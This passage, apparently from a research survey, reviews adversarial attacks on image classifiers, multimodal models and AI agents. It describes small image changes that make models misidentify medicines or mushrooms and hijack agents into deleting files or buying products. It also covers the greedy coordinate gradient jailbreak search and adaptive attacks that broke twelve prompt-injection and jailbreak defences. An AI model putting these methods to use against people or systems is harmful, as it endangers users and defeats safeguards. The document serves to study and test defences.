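The phishing data cannot rule out more sophisticated attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages the detector was uncertain about, but a successful gradient attack might make it confident that a page was harmless, and that page would not be in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

Their evidence on the effort and expense of attacks is harder to dismiss. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, many of which do not use deep learning, and an attacker has to get past all of them without immediate feedback. Yet only three of the 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021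 gave any cost in money.

Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them with no malicious purpose. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect intruders in computer networks, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no gradient attack has been confirmed.

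### Have generous assumptions held back defences?

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that unrealistic assumptions about attackers have harmed research. Reviewers expect a defence to protect an isolated model against an attacker with unlimited access, but accept attacks that rest on very generous assumptions. In 2023, two major security conferences published 21 papers on attacks of this type and only four on defences.

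Eykholt and colleagues give the example of an attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have the detection model and to know much of the hospital's access log. They estimate that even 30% of one week's log is nearly 25,000 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know roughly 140 entries.

One defence that would not count under the usual rules leaves the CIFAR-10 network unchanged but watches for users who submit nearly identical images, as most attacks do while they search. Without monitoring, PGD and the Square Attack each succeeded in all 100 trials against an adversarially trained network. With a monitor that stored the last 50 queries, PGD succeeded in 7 trials and the Square Attack in 13. The monitor raised no false alarms on the 10,000 ordinary test images.

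The Square Attack result is more meaningful than the PGD result, because an attacker who has the weights would run PGD on a private copy and send only the finished image, so the monitor would have nothing to compare it with. Eykholt and colleagues concede that an attacker could also train a substitute model on ordinary-looking queries, or hide the attack among unrelated images. With 35 rounds of unrelated images between attack steps, PGD succeeded in 25 trials and the Square Attack in 23. With longer gaps, nearly every attack succeeded.

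They reply that delay is useful in itself, because a company can block an account or investigate while the attacker is still searching. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that slowing an attacker down does not make a defence more robust. Both can be right, since slowing an attack does not make the model more accurate but may give the company time to stop it.

Reviewers have good reason to be suspicious of new defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the published defences they chose, so reviewers had probably accepted too many weak defences rather than rejected too many good ones. Attackers can also learn about a system through leaks, and Eykholt and colleagues themselves describe two. The face-recognition company Clearview AI left source code and passwords exposed on a badly configured server. The email-security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in message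 headers, which let researchers train a substitute and design emails that evaded the filter. If a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker has full access from the start.

Carlini and colleagues give a more general reason to assume a well-informed attacker. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay safe even when the attacker knows how it works, because designs are hard to keep secret. Specifying exactly what the attacker knows and may change also makes a claim refutable. A designer who says only that a network is "robust" can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, but a claim of 70% accuracy at 8/255 is shown to be false if someone finds an attack within that limit that lowers accuracy to 60%.

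They also point out that adversarial examples are worth studying to find rare failures, not only for security. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attack searches for the fault directly, which is useful even if no criminal would ever compute a gradient.

Researchers also use the benchmark to measure the gap between machine and human vision. For that purpose, it matters little whether the attacker is realistic, but invalid images matter a great deal because they make the human score uncertain.

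## Do small image changes still mislead today's multimodal models?

Several research groups showed in 2026 that small image changes still mislead multimodal models. They altered photographs by 8/255 to 16/255 per colour value, without access to the models' weights, and commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies then described things the photographs didn't show. The success rate ranged from a few percent to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the size of the change allowed and how the researchers defined success.

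The attacks targeted vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Unlike a CIFAR-10 classifier, these models have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker usually picks a second image and tries to make the model describe that image instead of the one it is shown.

### How a model turns a picture into vectors

Most vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, explain. A picture goes through four stages:

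1. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches.
2. The encoder computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each patch, and often one more for the whole picture.
3. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model combines the converted vectors with the user's question and writes an answer.

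The language model receives vectors computed from a picture, not the pixels. If an attacker alters the picture so that its vectors resemble those of another picture, the language model will answer questions as if it had been shown the other picture.

Many developers start from a ready-made public encoder such as CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions to give each picture a vector similar to its own caption's. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

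cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Because CLIP represents captions and pictures as vectors in the same space, an attacker can use either a phrase or a picture as the target.

The developers of closed models don't release their encoders, so an attacker relies on transfer. The attacker adjusts the pixels, within the budget, until several public encoders give the picture a vector close to the target's, then sends the picture to the closed model. A change that works on several encoders is more likely to work on one the attacker can't access.

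Some direct evidence suggests that different encoders represent pictures in similar ways. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 1,000 captioned photographs through public CLIP encoders and the encoders of two open vision-language models, then compared which photographs each encoder treated as alike. The later layers had similar structure across models, though for one pair of encoders the closest match was not between the final layers. Outsiders can't run this comparison on closed models, where the evidence for similarity is that the attacks work. Attacks can also transfer between different types of encoder. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used only CLIP encoders to make its altered pictures and improved on earlier attacks against five of six open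 models, whose encoders came from three different families.

Larger images also help the attacker. The images that Jia and colleagues altered have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. On a linear model, a well-chosen pattern's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of values, so at the same budget it would be seven times as large.

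### Accurate answers about the wrong picture

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues examined what harm such an attack could do. They wanted a minimum estimate of what an attacker could do, so they ran plain PGD against public CLIP encoders and used the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in most experiments. They tested the resulting images on six production models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick.

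The threat model of Zhang and colleagues involves an attacker, a model and an observer. The attacker supplies a picture and sometimes the question, the model answers, and the observer, usually an ordinary user, reads the answer next to a picture that looks normal. The attack succeeds if the answer serves the attacker's purpose and the observer has no reason to suspect anything. The model breaks none of its rules, because it answers honestly based on its encoder's representation of the picture. They call this authority laundering, since the attacker's falsehood gains the assistant's credibility. Training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests does not prevent it.

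One way to work out which attacks are possible is to imagine an attacker who can show the user one picture and the model another. Even this attacker couldn't make an honest model with access to current news answer "who died today?" with the name of a living person. But the attacker could take a screenshot of a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died, alter it so that the model recognises Elon Musk, and ask "who is it?" The model would answer "Elon Musk", and anyone who read that under the headline would take it as confirmation of his death.

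In one experiment, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and altered them towards the phrase "fake news". They asked each model about each photograph five times, for a total of 40 trials per model. In another experiment, they took photographs of ten celebrities, altered each one towards each of the other nine to make 90 pictures, and asked the models who was shown. The table gives the results in percent. The Gemini model tested on the historical photographs was Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

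| Model | Real event called fake | Real person not named | Attacker's chosen person named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0 | 84.4 | 22.2 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 95.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 87.8 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |

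The celebrity results are the more convincing of the two. Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, just as untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 are easier than targeted ones. A model is also very unlikely to name the chosen celebrity by accident, so even Gemini's 22.2% shows that the attack can steer its answers.

The models may also have called the altered historical photographs fake because they noticed the added noise, which would be a fair verdict, since the photographs really were altered. Zhang and colleagues found that models can notice such noise. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT all said that an original portrait and its altered copy showed different people, but when asked which image had been manipulated, they correctly identified the copy by its visible noise. The paper does not report a test with an equally strong change aimed at a neutral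 phrase, which would show how much of the "fake" verdict comes from the noise alone.

Some of the other cases could injure people. The researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that causes birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models called the pictured product safe to take during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a warning. This attack needed a budget of 32/255. Grok also endorsed eating a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, after the researchers altered its picture so that models would mistake it for an edible oyster mushroom.

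The same method gets pictures past content filters. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to edit photographs of ten public figures. After the researchers altered the photographs towards computer-generated faces, it accepted 86% of the same requests, and most of the results in a sample they checked still clearly showed the public figure. Three image generators that had refused to redraw sexually explicit pictures accepted 70% to 100% of altered versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the system that accepts or refuses requests depends on the misleading vectors, while the part that draws the new picture follows the visible content.

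### What limits these attacks

Zhang and colleagues chose their pictures and targets by hand, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on an arbitrary pair of pictures. But an attacker would also choose carefully, and could test a picture on a private account before posting it. Hand-picking is also less of a concern in the celebrity test, because it used every combination of the ten people.

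Text in the picture makes the attack harder because many of these models read text well. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed four times the usual budget. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed against every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked much better. In one test, all the models except Llama 4 Maverick named Elon Musk as the subject of an article about the death of a South Korean actor, whose name was in the text. Asking specifically what an article said about the person defeated the attack.

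A long answer can also expose the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes for their "Air Jordan styling", which might puzzle a user looking at the picture. Attackers who control the question can reduce this risk by asking for a one-sentence answer.

At 8/255 the noise is obvious in some pictures, but at 4/255 almost no attack made a model name the chosen celebrity. The noise may be visible for the same reason that the attack transfers to other models. When the researchers started from random pixels and aimed at the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words appeared in the picture. This suggests that the changes contain recognisable features of the target and don't just exploit quirks of one network. Attacks on the most robust CIFAR-10 networks likewise tend to alter features that people use to recognise objects.

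These experiments partly answer the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that no real attacker needs a change that people cannot notice. Someone who posts a misleading picture on a social network needs other users to see an ordinary photograph. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the method but do not report anyone using it to deceive the public.

### Newer models and randomly chosen pictures

Papers from September and October 2026 choose target pictures at random instead of hand-picking pairs. They also differ in how they measure success. The model under attack captions both the altered picture and the target picture, and a separate language model scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold.

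Nie and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. With a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one on CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models. Success rates ranged from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. An attack published in 2025 averaged only 36.2% on the same models with the same public encoders and budget, so the methods are improving quickly. Success still depends heavily on the budget. Across six of the ten models, the new attack averaged 81.4% at 16/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

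In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the newest models that any of these papers cover. They used 1,000 pairs of pictures, a budget of 16/255 and the same threshold of 0.5, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against these models. On the same pairs, the success rate fell from 69.6% for GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% for three versions of GPT-5.6, and from 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% for Claude Opus 5. It rose from 77.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

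Changing the threshold for success can change these figures more than changing the model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, count an attack as successful if it scores at least 0.3, but also give results for stricter thresholds. The table shows the success rate in percent at 16/255, on 100 pairs per model. In this version of the attack, the attacker first queries the target model 121 times per picture to find which regions most affect its answers.

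| Model | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 69 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85 | 59 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 31 | 11 |

The lenient threshold of 0.3 may be reasonable. Three people who did not know the scores reviewed 300 answers from a version of the attack that never queries the target model. They counted 77.7% as matching the target picture, close to the 79.3% that passed the 0.3 threshold. This suggests that a threshold of 0.5 rejects some answers that people would accept, at least with this judge and this scoring prompt.

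The papers report success rates against Claude that differ by more than their thresholds can explain. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran the same 2025 attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255 and measured 9% success, whereas Jia and colleagues measured 42.5% for the same attack, model and budget. The 9% figure comes from the more lenient threshold, which should have produced more successes. A sample of 100 pairs gives an imprecise estimate, but not imprecise enough to account for this gap. The two teams must have set up the attack or the model differently in some way that affects the result, so a single published figure for one model is not very reliable.

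The models differ even more at a budget of 8/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-5 and 46% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, but no attack they tried succeeded more than 5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues reported a 40% success rate for their own attack against a Claude 4.6 model at the same budget.

Nie and colleagues also ran two experiments that do not depend on a similarity score. In one, six commercial models answered questions about the original content of the pictures. Their average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered pictures to 16.1% on altered ones. The other tested content moderation. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often described the altered pictures as harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall. Letting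 a model reason for longer did not reliably help.

Cleaning the pictures before a model sees them gives limited protection. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods, including JPEG compression, smoothing filters and trained networks that remove noise, on pictures given to six commercial models. Without cleaning, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on this set of 100 pairs. JPEG compression reduced that only to 80.3%, and the best method, a trained network called DISCO, reduced it to 58.7%. They do not describe adapting their attack to these defences. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences of this kind on CIFAR-10, so the real protection is probably smaller.

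### Why image-based jailbreaks transfer poorly

Attackers can also use images to jailbreak a model, optimising the pixels so that it produces something its developer trained it to refuse. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues, in *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?*, and Bailey and colleagues, in *Image Hijacks*, explored ways to control a model's behaviour through images.

Images optimised to jailbreak particular models rarely work on others, as Schaeffer and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Zhang and colleagues cite it and two other papers as evidence that jailbreaks and hidden instructions in images transfer unreliably, while images that cause misrecognition transfer consistently. Their own experiments support only the claim about misrecognition, since they did not test image-based jailbreaks.

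The likely reason is that the two attacks have to control different parts of the system. To make a model mistake a death cap for an oyster mushroom, the attacker only has to produce vectors like those of a real oyster mushroom. Encoders trained on similar photographs represent oyster mushrooms in similar ways, and any capable language model can describe one. A jailbreak has to produce vectors that make one particular language model give an answer it would normally refuse to give. No ordinary photograph has that effect, so there may be no shared representation for the attacker to imitate. Vectors that override one model's training may have no effect on another model with different weights.

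Causing a model to misrecognise an image can sometimes achieve the same result as a jailbreak. The image generators that redrew explicit pictures produced forbidden content because they had misidentified the pictures, even though the attack had not weakened their tendency to refuse. This works only when the forbidden part is in the picture. If a user asks in plain words for instructions to make a weapon, making the model misrecognise an attached photograph does not make the request look harmless.

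### Image attacks on agents

An agent uses a model's answers to act, for example by clicking on a web page or typing a command, so one misread picture can lead to a purchase or a deleted file. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, a screenshot of search results for smartwatches. They had replaced one product photograph with a picture of a toy watch made of candy, altered so that a model would mistake it for an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others. This is a single example, but the attack did not require access to the agent's model.

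Two papers from late 2026 study attacks that try to make an agent take a specific action, and both assume the attacker has the weights of the agent's model. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents that operate a desktop computer run harmful commands. The user gives the agent a harmless task, such as writing a short note to a file, and during the task the agent visits a web page that contains the attacker's image. The researchers optimised the image separately for each of five open models, with a budget of about 32/255. The commands would copy a private key, change a configuration file, delete a folder or stop a security service, all inside isolated test machines.

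Across 600 cases, the model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5%. The agent's software recognised the command as an action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended harmful effect in 20.3%, or about 122 cases. An attack can fail because the software rejects the form of the command or because the agent types it into the wrong window, which offers some accidental protection. In some of the 122 cases, the agent ran the harmful command and then completed the user's task, which would make the attack harder to notice. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the image stayed in a fixed place on the page and every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands.

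*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that shop and book services online. Each agent receives a screenshot and a list of the items it can click, each with a label. The model replies with text such as "Click [21]", and the agent's software extracts the command and carries it out. The attacker can change only one picture on the page, such as a product photo, and wants the agent to choose that product.

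Earlier attacks of this kind mostly fail when researchers count only the clicks that the browser actually makes. Han and colleagues tested three, and the best succeeded 17.4% of the time on average. One reason is that labels change whenever the page loads with different products or in a different order, so an image optimised to produce "Click [21]" may select the wrong product. Han and colleagues designed their own image to work across many page arrangements and focused on the part of the model's reply that determines the click.

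With a budget of 16/255 on that one picture, the attack succeeded 91.9% of the time on average across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site. One of the agents completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider that the attacker wanted in 86.9% of runs. Agents seldom clicked the image when the product was irrelevant to the user's request. The attack succeeded least often on home services sites, where the pictures are smaller and users often ask for qualities that a photograph doesn't show, such as experience.

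These rates are close to the worst case. The 91.9% was measured on versions of the pages that the researchers had also used to optimise the image, although the users' requests were new. The researchers also tested only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack. The models were small and open, among them LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, and are much weaker than the commercial models in the transfer tests. Han and colleagues report that their images also worked on models they had not used for optimisation. This is less surprising than a transferable jailbreak would be, because every shopping agent already chooses products.

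Three existing defences for agents had only a limited effect on the attack. Han and colleagues also tried defences designed against it, but these reduced its success only when they made the agent substantially worse at ordinary tasks.

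## Are jailbreaks and prompt injections the same problem?

A jailbreak is an attempt by a model's user to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. In both cases, as in an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, someone searches for an input that makes a trained model fail. They differ from the image attack in what counts as a failure, what the attacker may change, and how much gradients help the search.

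Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ from each other. A jailbreak makes a model do something it should not do for anyone, while an injected instruction is often an ordinary request, such as to forward an email, that is wrong only because of who made it. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks, therefore count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy.

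### One search, two kinds of input

The attack on an image classifier is a search over pixel changes δ:

maximise L(x + δ, y)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote the jailbreak in nearly the same way. The attacker adds a suffix s of k tokens to a request q. The target t is the opening of an answer that agrees to the request:

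minimise −log p(t | q, s)  over every s of k tokens

Here p(t | q, s) is the probability that the model starts its answer with t. It is the product of the probabilities of t's tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose t has ten tokens. The model normally refuses, so it gives the first token a probability of 0.001, but once the answer has started that way, it gives each of the other nine a probability of 0.9. The loss is then about 7.9. A suffix that raises the first token's probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 1.1.

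The attack targets only the opening of the model's response because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Zou and colleagues also included the request in the target opening, because otherwise a suffix could get an agreeable opening by changing the subject.

The same formula covers prompt injection if q is the user's task, s is the planted text and t is the action the attacker wants.

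| | CIFAR-10 attack | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Anyone who can alter the picture | The user | A third party |
| Success | A wrong label | An answer that a judge considers harmful | An action the user did not ask for |
| Limit on the input | 8/255 per colour value | The length of the prompt | The material the attacker controls |
| Kind of input | Nearly continuous | Discrete tokens | Discrete tokens |
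| Strongest search so far | Gradients | Often people | Often people |

### What counts as success

On CIFAR-10, a program can tell whether an attack worked by comparing the model's label with the correct one. But Carlini pointed out in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that nobody has a function that returns 1 when an answer is harmful and 0 when it isn't. Researchers therefore use substitutes. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) searched each answer for a toxic phrase. Their check counted an answer as a successful attack even when the model swore at the user and then said it was joking.

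Most testers now use another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues object that many judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless to the attacker. Judges can also be attacked. And if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, so the defence will look nearly perfect. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that the choice of measure can change which one performs best.

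Testers also need a counterpart to clean accuracy, such as the share of harmless requests a model answers, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Two of the defences that Mia and colleagues tested blocked every request in one set, including the harmless ones.

Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks, because a program can check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file. The difficulty is building a realistic environment for the agent to work in. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates one, but adding each new task takes considerable work.

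### What the attacker may change

The image benchmark limits how much an attacker can change a picture, because a large enough change could alter the correct label. A jailbreak needs no such limit, because a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the prompt. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) add in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that no human checks the prompt, so the attacker gains little by making the change hard to notice. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead.

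Zou and colleagues suspect that the habit of limiting changes to the input delayed attacks like theirs. Earlier researchers mostly attacked text classifiers, and they had to preserve a sentence's meaning when they altered it, because misclassifying a meaningless string would not have shown a flaw in the classifier.

A chatbot's user can type anything, which makes the problem more realistic than the image version. Gilmer and colleagues complained that no real attacker seemed to be bound by the limits image researchers set on changes to a picture. But the strongest image defences depend on those limits. A certificate guarantees a model's prediction only against a stated set of changes, and adversarial training searches for attacks only within such a set.

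A month after Zou and colleagues' attack appeared, other researchers published a certified defence against it. The defence uses a second model to check every part of the prompt and refuses if any part looks like a harmful request. Its guarantee assumes that the prompt contains such a request. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues replaced the harmful words with bland ones and searched for a suffix that would restore the harmful meaning. In their example, the second model flagged neither the reworded request nor the suffix, and the chatbot began to comply. The attack fell outside the guarantee's assumptions, so it did not disprove the guarantee.

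Some attackers can also change the model. Training an image classifier to give wrong answers would be a pointless attack, because anyone with the weights can do it. Training a language model can make sense as an attack, because the attacker may want information the model holds and not care whether it still works properly afterwards.

### Why gradients help less with words

A pixel value of 117 can become 119, and the attacker can then measure the gradient again. A token can only be swapped for another token, and there is no valid input halfway between two words. A language model does turn each token into a vector, so an attacker can compute gradients, but following them leads to vectors that match no word. Zou and colleagues therefore used gradients only to make a shortlist, in a method they call greedy coordinate gradient:

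1. Start with an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens.
2. Compute the gradient at each position, which gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other token stood there.
3. Shortlist the most promising replacements for each position.
4. Pick 512 of these single swaps at random, and run the model on each one to measure the real loss.
5. Keep the best swap, and repeat for 500 rounds.

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about a million single-token swaps in each round, and the search tests one in 2,000 of them. Finding one suffix still takes 256,000 runs of the model, whereas PGD on an image typically takes a few dozen gradients. Jain and colleagues estimate the difference in computation at five to six orders of magnitude.

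The search worked much better than earlier ones. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, and the suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests. An older method that chose in advance which position to change succeeded on 35%. When Zou's team optimised a separate suffix for each request, the success rate was only 56%.

Several experiments suggest that the discrete input limits the attack, and that the models are no more robust than image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by changing its token vectors directly, without requiring them to match real words. This is essentially PGD without the projection. It produced the agreeable opening for every request, after 8.8 steps on average. Only someone with the weights can run this attack, since a chatbot accepts text and not vectors. The researchers also set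 no limit on how far the vectors could move.

Carlini and colleagues made a similar comparison a month before Zou and colleagues' paper. The best existing text search made Vicuna, another open model, produce a toxic phrase 8% of the time. PGD on the pixels of an accompanying image succeeded every time against four models that also accept images, including some built on Vicuna.

Carlini and colleagues then checked whether the text searches were too weak. They used brute force to find short inputs that made GPT-2, an older model, produce an unlikely word, then tested whether the searches could find any input with the same effect. A solution always existed, but the best search found one in only 11.1% of cases. With ten times as many tokens, it still found one in only 30.6%. They conjectured that a better search would break models that seemed safe, and Zou and colleagues built one within weeks.

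A failed search is still weak evidence of safety. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with no added defence. Suffix search succeeded 0% of the time, while another attack, AutoDAN, succeeded 76% of the time. A tester who had run only the suffix search would have reported that the model was perfectly robust. Relying on a single attack can lead to the same mistake on CIFAR-10.

People often do better than any of these programs. When suffixes failed against GPT-3.5, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and the model then answered nearly all of them. People can't do the same with images, because nobody can find the right pixel changes by hand.

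### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

By 2025 researchers had published many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and most had tested theirs on fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose searches such as Zou's. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapting their methods to each one. Researchers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates against most of the twelve.

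All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the results, selects the best and uses them to propose more. The researchers carried it out in four ways:

- **Gradients**, as in suffix search.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a language model writes attacks and its weights change to favour the ones that score well.
- **Evolutionary search**, in which a language model rewrites the most successful attacks so far.
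- **People**, more than 500 of them, in an online competition.

They tested each defence with the attack method they thought most likely to work, rather than with every method. The table gives the highest success rate they describe for an automated attack.

| Defence | Meant to stop | How it works | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Injection | Marks the text to trust | Over 95 |
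| Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95 |
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| StruQ | Injection | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Injection | Trains the model on attacks | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection | Separate detectors | Over 90 each |
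| PIGuard | Injection | Separate detector | 71 |
| MELON | Injection | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95 |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, needs a different measure because the attacker had to both get past its detector and make the model do a different task from the one the user set. The attack got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

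MELON checks for prompt injection by running the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same action, an injected instruction probably caused it. An attack designed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attackers knew how the check worked, so MELON's protection depended partly on secrecy.

The three training-based defences failed in a way already seen with image models. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks but may still be vulnerable to others. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% attack success on AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the adapted search reached 96% in the same environment. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 avoids this problem by running a new attack on every batch, which is practical when an attack takes ten gradient computations but hardly practical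 when it takes 256,000 runs of a large model.

The human participants succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of participants broke it. Still, the result is the reverse of that for image classifiers, where simple programs have always beaten people. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks the least reliable of the automated methods and recommend the other three.

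These percentages describe attackers in a strong position. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation, and their search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. They used different test sets for different defences, so we cannot conclude from PIGuard's 71% that it is better than Spotlighting. They also accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers. The results still refute the original claims, because a defence that stops only attacks written before it existed has not been tested against anyone trying to get past it.

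### The case that the field has gone backwards

Rando and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, are more pessimistic. In their position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, they argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, and that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress.

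The argument that the new attacks are harder to define rests largely on the problems with judges and unlimited inputs. The paper adds that it is unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output but learns nothing new.

They argue that this makes the problems harder to solve. Without a formal goal and a bounded set of inputs, a designer has no precise guarantee to prove and no clear worst case to train on. Existing defences are therefore improvised, and nobody can state exactly how much security they provide.

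Evaluation is also harder because many leading models are closed and their developers change them without notice. If an attack fails today, an outside researcher can't tell whether the cause was a new filter, a retrained model or bad luck. By contrast, anyone can download the CIFAR-10 networks from 2017 and attack them again.

Rando and colleagues accept research that attacks real systems, but they ask each paper to state whether it aims to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, they recommend narrow problems with exact rules, such as attacks limited to a prefix of fixed length. They argue that if researchers can't solve a small, well-defined problem, they have little hope of solving the vague one that contains it.

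A company that keeps its weights secret and sees every query could in principle defend its model well even if the 8/255 problem stays unsolved, because it faces a different attacker. The 8/255 problem is hard partly because its attacker has the weights and can adjust thousands of values freely. The argument about measurement is harder to answer. The twelve defences all looked effective until someone attacked them properly, and the field had no routine test that would have exposed their weaknesses earlier.

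### Reasons to think text is easier to defend

Rando and colleagues also raise objections to their own position. One is that a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and never for pictures of cats, whereas a chatbot could refuse to give bomb instructions in every case. Some researchers have looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that signals a forbidden answer, so that a single check could block such answers in any context.

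Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden request into questions that are harmless on their own, and that researchers have already broken some defences based on internal signals. The objection also barely applies to prompt injection. An email assistant can't always refuse to forward emails, because its user will sometimes want it to. It has to work out whose instruction it is following, which depends on context as much as telling a cat from guacamole does.

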